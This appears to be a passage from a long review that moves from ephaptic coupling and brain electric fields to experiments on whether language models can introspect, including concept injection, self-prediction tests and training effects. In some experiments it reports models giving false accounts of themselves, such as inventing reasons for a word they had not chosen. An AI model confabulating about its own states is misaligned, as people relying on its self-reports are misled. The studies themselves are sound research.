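An electric field might avoid this problem, because it is physically separate from the neurons that produce it. When current crosses a neuron's membrane, it changes the voltage in the fluid outside. In *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012) identify synaptic currents as the main source of these changes, with smaller contributions from other currents. The voltages from many cells add up, and when the cells are active in sync, the total can be large enough for scalp electrodes to detect.

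An electric field exists wherever voltage differs from place to place, and its strength here is the change in voltage per millimetre. The field slightly changes the voltage across the membrane of any neuron in it, without a synapse. Physiologists call this ephaptic coupling. *Field Effects in the CNS Play Functional Roles* (Weiss and Faber, 2010) describes it as well established in epilepsy but less clear in healthy brains. *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects* (Shifman and Lewis, 2017) notes that many neuroscientists assumed it was negligible outside a few special circuits, because such fields are diffuse and affect cells indiscriminately.

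Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, used slices of ferret visual cortex that produce a slow rhythm on their own. Applying an electric field strengthened the rhythm and synchronized it with the field. The weakest effective field was about 0.5 millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm), within the range that living brains produce. Fields that copied recordings from living animals had similar effects.

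They then connected a slice to a computer that measured its activity and applied a matching field in real time. The rhythm became more regular when the added field reinforced the slice's own field, and less regular when it opposed it. "These general fields are not just a passive phenomenon," McCormick said in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The wave*. The feedback experiment supports this claim more directly than the first one because it changed the field while the neurons were producing it, although the added field still came from electrodes.

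Anastassiou, Perin, Markram and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, used drugs to block the synapses in slices of rat cortex, so that neurons affected by an electric field would not also affect each other through them. They used up to 12 fine glass electrodes, one of which produced an oscillating field while others measured the voltage just inside and outside a neuron. The field changed the voltage across the membrane by less than 0.5 mV. That voltage must rise by about 25 mV for a resting neuron to fire, so the field alone never made one fire.

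When the researchers injected a steady current that kept neurons firing two to four times per second, the field left the number of spikes unchanged but shifted their timing. They measured the shift by drawing each spike as an arrow that points to its place in the field's cycle and averaging the arrows, just as in Kuramoto's model. With a field of one cycle per second, 25 neurons gave these results:

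| Field (mV/mm) | Length of the average arrow | Spikes in the favoured half of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.046 | 53% |
| 1.49 | 0.060 | 54% |
| 2.96 | 0.098 | 56% |
| 5.86 | 0.145 | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the arrow lengths, assuming that the neurons' preference rises and falls smoothly over the cycle. Without a field, it would be 50%. Anastassiou and colleagues describe the fields as strongly entraining the spikes. That seems too strong a description of a shift from 50% to 59%, in a field slightly above the 5 mV/mm that they treat as the usual upper limit in living brains. But the effect is real, and a small bias shared by thousands of cells could add up. The effect appeared in four neighbouring neurons recorded at once, although they could not signal to each other. Faster fields had less effect, and at 30 cycles per second only the strongest field made a significant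 difference.

The team suggests that such a weak field can matter by changing when a neuron fires. If a neuron's voltage takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 mV before it fires, it rises by 0.1 mV per millisecond, so an extra 0.5 mV makes it fire 5 milliseconds earlier.

Neither experiment shows that one group of neurons can influence another through a field that the first group produces. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues, 2021) came closer. In slices of cortex, without an electrode supplying the field, the slow rhythm of one column affected the rhythm of a neighbouring column that had no synaptic connection to it, provided that the layers of the two columns lined up. However, this shows one part of the cortex affecting another, rather than the whole brain affecting single neurons.

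There is less evidence from living brains. *Fields or firings?* describes work from Dominique Durand's laboratory that found ephaptic effects in anaesthetised rats, but in a waking brain the effects of fields are very hard to separate from those of synapses.

### Fields as conductors of memory

In *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller (2023) make the much larger proposal that electric fields help tie together the several brain areas whose neurons are involved in a memory, "like the conductor of an orchestra". Their data come from monkeys that remembered the location of a dot for a short time and then looked towards it. They analysed the recordings with machine learning and Haken's synergetics, in which a few slow variables govern many fast ones.

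A result that Pinotsis and Miller reported the year before matters more for whole-part causation. The neurons that are active for a remembered location vary from trial to trial, but the fields they estimated for that location were more stable. They suggested that the field acts as a guard rail for the neurons. If so, the collective state would stay stable while its parts changed, and would constrain what those parts do.

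The field's stability alone is weak evidence that the field affects single neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each vary independently by about 10 spikes per second from one trial to the next. Their average varies by only about 1 spike per second, whether or not that average affects any of them. A field that sums the currents of many neurons should be stable for the same reason.

Pinotsis and Miller also used mathematical models to estimate the fields from recordings of neural activity. Any information in the estimated fields was therefore already in the recorded activity, though perhaps not in that of any single neuron. The results are compatible with fields that guide memory, but they don't rule out that synapses alone guide it and the field only reflects their activity. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the field during the delay and testing whether the monkey looks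 in the wrong place.

*The goo that binds us*, a paper sympathetic to field theories, cites detailed computer models of neurons in which fields of 1 to 5 mV/mm shift spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds. This roughly agrees with the slice experiments, so the physics is plausible. Such models do not show whether shifts of this size organise a memory.

### How a field differs from an emergent property

The loop between neurons and the brain's electric field is at least coherent, because nothing in it has to cause itself. The field spreads almost instantly, but a neuron's membrane takes time to respond. The field at one moment makes a neuron fire a little early, and that spike then changes the field at a later moment.

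Kim's exclusion argument does not rule out fields as causes. A field is an effect of membrane currents, whereas a doubt, on Kim's account, is not an effect of the neural activity it arises from. The field can in turn affect membrane voltage, much as a chemical released at a synapse does. But this makes the field an ordinary physical step in a causal chain, not an emergent property with powers of its own.

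If someone says instead that the population's synchrony changes the neuron, the exclusion argument applies in full. Synchrony consists in the timing of the individual cells, and their currents are enough to produce the field and all its effects.

An electric field can also affect neurons without coming from a whole population of them. In the slices with blocked synapses, an electrode produced the field, and the neurons still followed it. In the cerebellum, the endings of basket cells wrap around the place where a Purkinje cell starts its impulses. *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* describes evidence that they can inhibit the cell almost at once through their electric field, which is ephaptic coupling from a few cells to one. In all these cases, the best candidate for the cause is the field at the neuron's own membrane, whatever produced it.

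### Holding the collective state constant

Varying the other neurons while keeping their collective state the same would give better evidence for whole-part causation. For example, 300 neurons in a population of 1,000 might fire in a shared rhythm, and the firing of one further neuron in the same tissue might depend on that rhythm. An experimenter could first replace many of the 300 with others without changing the rhythm's strength or timing, and then, in a second condition, change just as many neurons but let the rhythm weaken.

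If the neuron's firing depends on the collective state, it should stay the same in the first condition and change in the second. If it depends on particular connections, it should change in the first condition too. Researchers can already use light-sensitive proteins to make chosen neurons fire in living mice, but keeping a rhythm constant while changing which neurons take part in it would be difficult.

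In a model, the outcome can follow directly from the equation. *Can ephapticity contribute to brain complexity?* uses a simplified neuron whose voltage V changes according to

dV/dt = aV² + bV − cF + I

where F represents the surrounding field, I is other input, and a, b and c are constants. If four neighbours contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to F, or 1 each, the total is 4 either way and the neuron behaves identically. A simulation of this equation would pass the test, but only because its designers let the field enter as a single number.

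In real tissue, synapses could also produce a positive result by averaging. Suppose the neuron receives input from 10 of the 1,000 cells. When 300 of the cells take part in the rhythm, about 3 of the neuron's inputs do, but that number typically varies by 1.4, or nearly half, depending on which 300 they are. With 100 inputs, about 30 take part, and the number varies by about 4, or 15%. The more inputs a neuron has, the less it matters which cells are active. A result produced by averaging would still have some value, because the collective state makes the difference to a neuron that responds only to the average. Sperry's opponents could agree with that without accepting that the whole has any new power.

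The experimenter would also have to measure the field at the neuron itself, because two patterns of activity with the same overall rhythm can produce different fields there. The voltage from a small source of current is inversely proportional to distance, so an active cell 100 micrometres away contributes twice as much as an equally active one at 200. If the neuron's firing changes with the local field while the overall rhythm stays the same, the local field is the better explanation. No known mechanism would explain firing that changed with the overall rhythm while the local field and synaptic input stayed the same. Such a result would be evidence for the kind of whole-part causation that Kim denied, but no experiment has found it.

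## Whether large language models can detect their own internal states

A language model's statements about itself are weak evidence of introspection, because the model has learned from many people's accounts of their own minds. This doesn't rule out introspection, since people also learn from others how to talk about their minds. But Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and misdescribe how they calculate.

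Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's activations without changing its input text, then ask the model whether it detected anything.

### Injecting a concept

In work first published in October 2025, Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. To make a vector for "bread", he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference should represent bread rather than the request. If a layer had only three units, with activations of (4, 1, 2) for bread and (1, 1, 3) on average, the vector would be (3, 0, −1). Injecting it at strength 2 would add (6, 0, −2) to the layer's activations.

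The model first read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. It was then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and said yes before naming the right concept. The order matters because a vector for bread will soon make the model write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was wrong.

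Together with the injection, these rules cover the first three of Lindsey's criteria: accuracy, dependence on the internal state, and a route that stays inside the model. The fourth, that the model register its state as a state, is harder to test. Pushing the model towards the word "bread" doesn't obviously make it say "yes", so Lindsey thinks it must first register something about the injected thought, perhaps only that the thought is out of place.

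Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. But some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave frequent false alarms.

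The models usually failed to detect weak injections. Very strong ones made them write nonsense or confuse their own identity, as in "fruits and vegetables are good for me". After an injection of "ocean", one answer denied any injected thought but then said that the ocean remained calm, so the vector had affected the model's words even though the model did not report it.

Lindsey also tested whether a model might say yes only because that let it talk about the concept. He changed the question so that a model that detected nothing could name any concept, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. The ability evidently depends a lot on the prompt.

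### Text, intentions and silent thoughts

To test whether an injected vector makes the model misread its input, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both, and all the models did much better than chance.

Lindsey then tested whether models can recall what they meant to say. Developers can write words into a model's answer, a practice called prefilling. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled the answer "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But if he injected the bread vector into its activations during the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often answered that it had meant to say the word and invented a reason for having thought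 of bread. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the bread vector after the prefilled answer did not have a similar effect.

The text was the same with and without the injection, so the change in the model's answer must have come through its activations. The model seems to compare its output with a trace of the output it was about to produce, which is closer to a corollary discharge than to a judgement of confidence. This comparison can fail. The model had not chosen the word, and its report was false because it depended on an internal state that Lindsey had altered.

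The last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, for example, and compared their activations during the writing with the aquarium vector. The activations were closer to the vector when he told the model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, though they were often closer than usual even when he told it not to. Promising a reward had much the same effect as giving an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the trace of aquariums faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on the words. Every model showed some control, but Lindsey concedes that this may not require introspection, because attention tends to carry along traces of any word in the prompt.

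Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, in all the experiments. He used few prompts, the vectors may represent more than the word he intended, and training had not exposed any model to injections. The models may have invented details in their answers, such as an injected thought feeling "overly intense". He thinks several narrow mechanisms are a simpler explanation than one general ability, partly because the intention test worked best at a different layer from the detection test. He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% rate is a result for models from 2025, not a limit on later ones.

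### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained to predict that behaviour, which Binder and colleagues took as a sign of privileged access.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered another explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A twin may predict a person better than a stranger does without any access to her thoughts. Models likewise predict similar models better, and each model is most similar to itself. According to Lindsey, the study found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that the study used fairly small models.

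Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without special training. In one task, a model had to name a particular word, such as the fifth, in an answer it had not yet written. On average across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but this could also be because a model is more similar to itself than other models are.

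Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to forecast immediately which side of a moral dilemma it would choose after long reasoning. These forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. They say this "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour. That seems too strong, because asking for a forecast may just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. This explanation fits their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, whose attention spread more widely over the text when it made a forecast.

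Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights. A model might learn, for example, to count a flat's size three times as heavily as its distance from work. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their choices, and further training improved the reports. General knowledge doesn't help a model guess random weights, so this is better evidence of self-knowledge than Binder's. But Singh and colleagues report that Plunkett's team accepts that the models may have stored a fact about themselves without monitoring their decisions as they made them, just as a woman can know that she is an impatient person without noticing that she is impatient now.

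### When the input gives the answer away

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report their current activations. They showed a model a list of sentences, each with one of two labels, and asked it to label new ones. Each label depended on where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a direction in activation space. Models did better than chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their activations.

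Singh and colleagues object that a label derived from activations can still be easy to guess from the sentence. The sentences described good and bad actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. If a direction separates the bad actions from the good, the model only has to tell right from wrong to guess the label. When they shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer matched any obvious meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. For directions chosen by a different method, simple classifiers given only the input matched or beat the model.

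Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to rate, on separate three-step scales, how strongly they internally favoured the answer they remembered and the answer in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that received only the names "France" and "Rome" from the prompt.

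| Strength of | Model's report correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer, Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| Suggested answer, Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| Remembered answer, Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| Suggested answer, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

These results show that success on such tasks is not evidence of privileged access. They don't show that models lack it, since a model could have access to its activations and still be unable to pick out an arbitrary direction from a list of examples.

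### Injected thoughts and suggestive prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection avoids this problem, because the text is the same with and without the injection, but they question what the model detects. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a yes from the model could mean either.

In additional trials, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. This makes the model's state unusual without any injection. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only that there was an injected thought or that there was no intervention, both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they also often reported an injected thought after the prompt about obsession.

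Singh and colleagues then let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text, and none of them could reliably tell where the disturbance came from. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often. Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened, so its failure is weaker evidence than Llama's that the models mistake prompts for injections. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed.

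In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) told the model in some prompts that they had retrained its weights, when they had actually changed its activations. The model did about as well as when they described the change correctly.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a related test that uses pictures. For example, the experimenters might show a model a photograph of a laptop while injecting the concept "airplane". The model has to name the object it sees, say whether anything was injected, and name the injected concept. The experimenters can then count how often the model mistakes an injected concept for something in the picture.

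### Noticing without knowing what

A correct answer in Lindsey's experiment requires both noticing an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured these separately, repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's figures were 4% to 32% for detection and 1% to 13% for naming. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, but this was tested in only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

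The models often made the same wrong guess. "Apple" made up about 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one, at 21%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial detection of the injected content should have made related words more likely, such as "fire" or "mountain" for "volcano".

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming much more than detection. Replacing "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the injected word raised Qwen's correct naming from 6% to 24% at one layer, while detection rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it still detected injections almost as often, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending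 on the layer.

The models therefore seem to notice that something is wrong and then guess what it is, until the vector, which is still being applied, leads them to the right word. Lindsey had also thought that the noticing was what needed explaining. Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

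Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was better at identifying the content of its internal states. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, so it could later use only the stored traces of that processing. They then asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine. In the best condition, it almost always recognised "programming" and usually recognised "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

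Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made a concept more likely to come up without the model recognising it as injected. This explanation is less plausible when the model has to answer with a number and the order of the list changes, because the vector doesn't directly favour any number. But the model could still choose whichever item best matched the altered traces. That would show that the model has access to the content, but not that it represents the thought as its own.

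### A shift towards yes

Injecting a vector might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small models by comparing their answers to the question about an injected thought with their answers to a factual question whose correct answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, answers to the two questions shifted towards yes by almost identical amounts (r = 0.999). The paper acknowledges that this may not be true of larger models.

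Lindsey also asked unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting answers can hide a shift. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose yes scores 10 below no when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, and 5 below no when it is asked about an injected thought. If an injection raises the score for yes by 3 in both cases, the probability of yes rises from 0.005% to 0.09% for the flat Earth question and from 0.7% to 12% for the injected thought question. In 100 answers to each question, only the second change would be noticeable.

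The post compared such scores in 14 open models. On average, injections shifted answers to the question about thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, but the models differed widely. Answers to the question about thoughts shifted much more in two small models and much less in two others. Injections mostly seemed to bring the scores for yes and no closer together, so firm yes answers moved towards no.

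This explains some "yes" answers, but probably not the examples in Lindsey's paper. In those runs, the software always chose the most likely next token. Bringing the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together can make "yes" more likely, but it can't put "yes" ahead of "no".

The post also asked models about "oceans" after injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". Their answers shifted towards "yes" by about the same amount in both cases. The post takes this as evidence against introspection, but the result is also consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect injections without identifying their content.

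Lederman and Mahowald's controls gave mixed results. Injections did not generally make Qwen say yes to plain factual questions. But at one layer and strength where the effect on introspection was strong, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than it gave any of these false answers.

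Pearson-Vogel and colleagues directly measure the probability that a model will answer "yes", which lets them detect small changes. With a plain question, an injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The probability barely changed for questions with obvious answers, but it changed by up to 26 percentage points for tricky ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

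Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a passage of meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Some of these differences between prompts are hard to explain as better or worse introspection.

### Finding the altered token

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model has to locate a change and cannot do so merely by becoming more likely to answer "yes". The model saw ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They used only the model's scores for the first token of its answer, so it could not learn anything from its own words,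 and they did not need another model to grade it.

| | Right token named after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. But the results depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues tested only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so average concepts would probably give lower figures.

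Two controls make the result more convincing. When the concept's name appeared in the text without an injection, the models rarely pointed to it, so they were not just picking out an odd word. The models also located injected random vectors of the same size less often than chance, so they must respond to something besides the size of the disturbance.

Zou and colleagues also answer Singh's objection about anomalies. In their view, detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the model's report depends on an internal change, doesn't come from its own output, and is more than a direct translation of the injected vector into words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar argument, that a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea that a vector has been injected.

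This seems right if introspection means only making a report that is caused by an internal state and that the speaker doesn't infer from the input. A person who says "something feels off" may be introspecting even if she can't say what it is. Singh and colleagues mean something stronger, a dedicated ability to inspect one's own states, and they don't claim that Lindsey said he had found it. So the two sides disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves.

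### Privileged access

Concept injection gives good evidence that some models have privileged access to some altered states. An observer who sees only the text can't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, and so would be right half the time if the two were equally common. Even by Lindsey's strict standard, Opus 4.1 was right on 20% of trials with an injection and nearly all trials without one, which averages about 60%. The localisation task rules out more alternative explanations, though only in smaller models and with selected concepts. The evidence that models can tell which concept was injected is weaker.

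It is less clear whether models have privileged access to their normal states. Lindsey's forced answers are probably the best evidence, because models may also need to check their earlier intentions in ordinary conversations. But without an injection, an observer could often tell from the text alone that "bread" was an odd reply. Similarity can explain why models predict themselves well, and inputs alone can explain the successes that Singh and colleagues examined. None of these experiments shows that a model uses information an outsider couldn't infer when it says it is unsure of a medical answer.

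### Second-order computation

The evidence for second-order computation is much weaker. The simplest first-order explanation is the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, which reports a change whenever an activation vector gets too large. That rule is unlikely, because the models did not locate the random vectors, which were just as large. But a slightly better rule could still explain the results, such as reporting any strongly active concept that doesn't fit the surrounding text. A model already has to track what fits the text to predict the next word, and it could do so without representing its own processing as such.

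A model that can't tell an injection from a suggestive prompt may still perform second-order computation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could represent its own thoughts without knowing where they came from.

A better test would give the model a separate task, such as adding two numbers. Experimenters could inject one of two vectors that are equally strong and equally out of place, where only one tends to make the sum wrong. An anomaly detector should report both equally often, but a model that represents its own calculation should also be able to report, before it gives the sum, that the sum will probably be wrong when that vector is injected.

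Animal research also suggests looking for parts of a model that affect its reports but not its performance on the task. For example, drugs changed how monkeys used an escape option without affecting their judgement of motion. Zou and colleagues came fairly close to finding such parts when they identified components that could stop a model from reporting an injection even while others still supplied the injection's location. But reporting the injection was the whole task in their experiment, so the result can't show whether the model monitors any other processing.

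## Scale, training and small circuits as sources of self-monitoring in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models seem to gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that small models did no better than chance at tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, while models above a certain size did much better. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent. Their definition, which *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes, also requires that nobody could have predicted the ability from the trend in smaller models.

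"Emergent" in this sense describes a difference between large and small models, not between a whole and its parts. If self-monitoring emerged this way, it would give some support to Hofstadter's view that only a rich enough system can reflect on itself. A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights and other numbers that training adjusts. The models that have passed some test of detecting injected concepts range from a one-billion-parameter model trained for the task to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

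### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a sudden jump in a model's score can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time, independently of the others, answers correctly 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy per token improves steadily.

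The larger model can still do something useful that the smaller one can't, because a telephone number works only if every digit is right. But the jump in performance is no longer a reason to think that something new has appeared inside the model.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence, such as using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

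Scoring does not explain every jump. During training, a model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, sometimes stays level for a while and then drops abruptly, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes. Loss is already a continuous measure. The same paper reports that chance affects which models have an ability: it varies between models of the same size that started from different random weights, and between steps of a single training run. The researchers could also produce an ability early by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. (A head is one of the parallel parts of an attention step, and each head selects positions in the text and copies information from them.)

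Chance variation between training runs can look like a threshold in model size. Suppose an ability appears in 20% of training runs at one size and 80% at a larger size. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of finding the ability only in the larger model, and might conclude that the ability requires that size.

### Confidence and size

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models are well calibrated when they judge their own answers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. When a well-calibrated model rates answers as 70% likely to be correct, about 70% of them are correct. The researchers also trained several models to predict whether they knew an answer.

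This suggests that one kind of metacognition improves with size, but a model can be well calibrated without monitoring its own processing. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly and 40% of questions about obscure films. If it reports 90% confidence for every capital and 40% for every film, it is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence depends only on the topic. A stronger test would compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to equally hard questions, as neuroscientists have done with rats and monkeys.

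### A signal too weak to change the answer

An all-or-nothing score can also hide introspection. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a forerunner of the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Vogel (2025) injected the concept "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered no, but the injection had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%, a change that would be hard to notice from the answers alone.

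Vogel then lengthened the prompt in different ways. The last column, calculated from her figures, shows how many times the injection multiplied the odds of "yes".

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.15% | 0.52% | 3.5 times |
| With an explanation of how introspection could work | 0.76% | 53% | about 150 times |
| The same, but with the wrong location for the injection | 3.3% | 22% | about 8 times |
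| With meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | about 220 times |

The odds suggest that the filler made the model at least as sensitive to the injection as the explanation did, and that the explanation mainly made the model more likely to say yes in general. The filler may have had this effect because the injection covered every token of the longer prompt. Length is not the only factor, though, since the prompt with the wrong location was about as long and had a much smaller effect. Vogel instead takes the gap between 53% and 4.2% as a sign that the explanation did more than lengthen the prompt.

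So a small model that always answers no may still carry information about the injection. Vogel also estimated the model's answer after each layer. "Yes" became more likely from about layer 46 and then much less likely in the last two layers, so those layers seem to suppress part of the signal.

### Comparing models of different sizes

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* compares six models directly. The researchers injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. A general shift towards "yes" can't help with this task. These are the results for three Llama models:

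| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer and strength, five sentences (chance 20%) | 20% or less | about 65% | about 88% |
| Average over layers and strengths, ten sentences (chance 10%) | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| The same average after training on the task | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |

In the top row, the ability seems to appear between one and three billion parameters. In the second row, the same models improve only gradually. Neither measure is ideal, because the best setting overstates a model's ability and the average includes injections too weak or too late to have much effect. The paper also reports a best score of 100% for the two larger models with ten sentences, which is odd because they scored lower with five.

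In another task, models had to identify which of two sentences contained the stronger injection. Three Gemma models, with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters, had best scores of roughly 85%, 90% and 95%, against 50% for guessing. If this ability requires a minimum model size, the smallest of the three already exceeds it.

Results from larger models are less consistent. With the explanatory document in the prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 88.6% accuracy in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, higher than in their 32-billion-parameter model. But the document lowered accuracy in a Llama model of nearly the same size as the larger Qwen. Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, and the models also differ in their training.

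### Preference training

The clearest evidence that size is not enough comes from versions of a single model, OLMo-3.1-32B, that all have 32 billion parameters. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, tested the versions released at each stage of training. Post-training consisted of supervised finetuning on sample dialogues, then preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, and finally reinforcement learning.

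Macar and colleagues asked a language model whether it detected an injected thought, testing it before post-training, after supervised finetuning and after preference training. They scored each version by subtracting the share of yes answers on trials without an injection from the share on trials with one, so a model that can't tell the difference scores about zero. Before post-training, the model often answered yes when nothing had been injected. Its score was −11.5 percentage points after supervised finetuning and rose to 9.8 after preference training, when it gave almost no false alarms. Even then, it both detected the injection and named the concept on only 3.5% of trials.

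Gemma 3 27B showed a similar contrast. Before post-training, its answer was yes on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on about 40% of trials with one. After post-training, it scored 38.2 points.

The preference training used a method called direct preference optimisation. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Write a for the amount by which the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, and b for the same amount for the rejected answer. Training reduces

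loss = −log σ(β(a − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

and β is a constant. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If a reaches 3 and b falls to −2, the loss drops to 0.47. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the answers. Training on preferred answers alone gives it no examples of what to avoid.

To find out whether this contrast matters, Macar and colleagues trained the finetuned OLMo on 5,000 pairs in several ways:

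| Training | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 14.4 |
| A different method that also contrasts the answers | 14.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers swapped at random | 0.6 |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Preferred and rejected answers always swapped | −21.8 |

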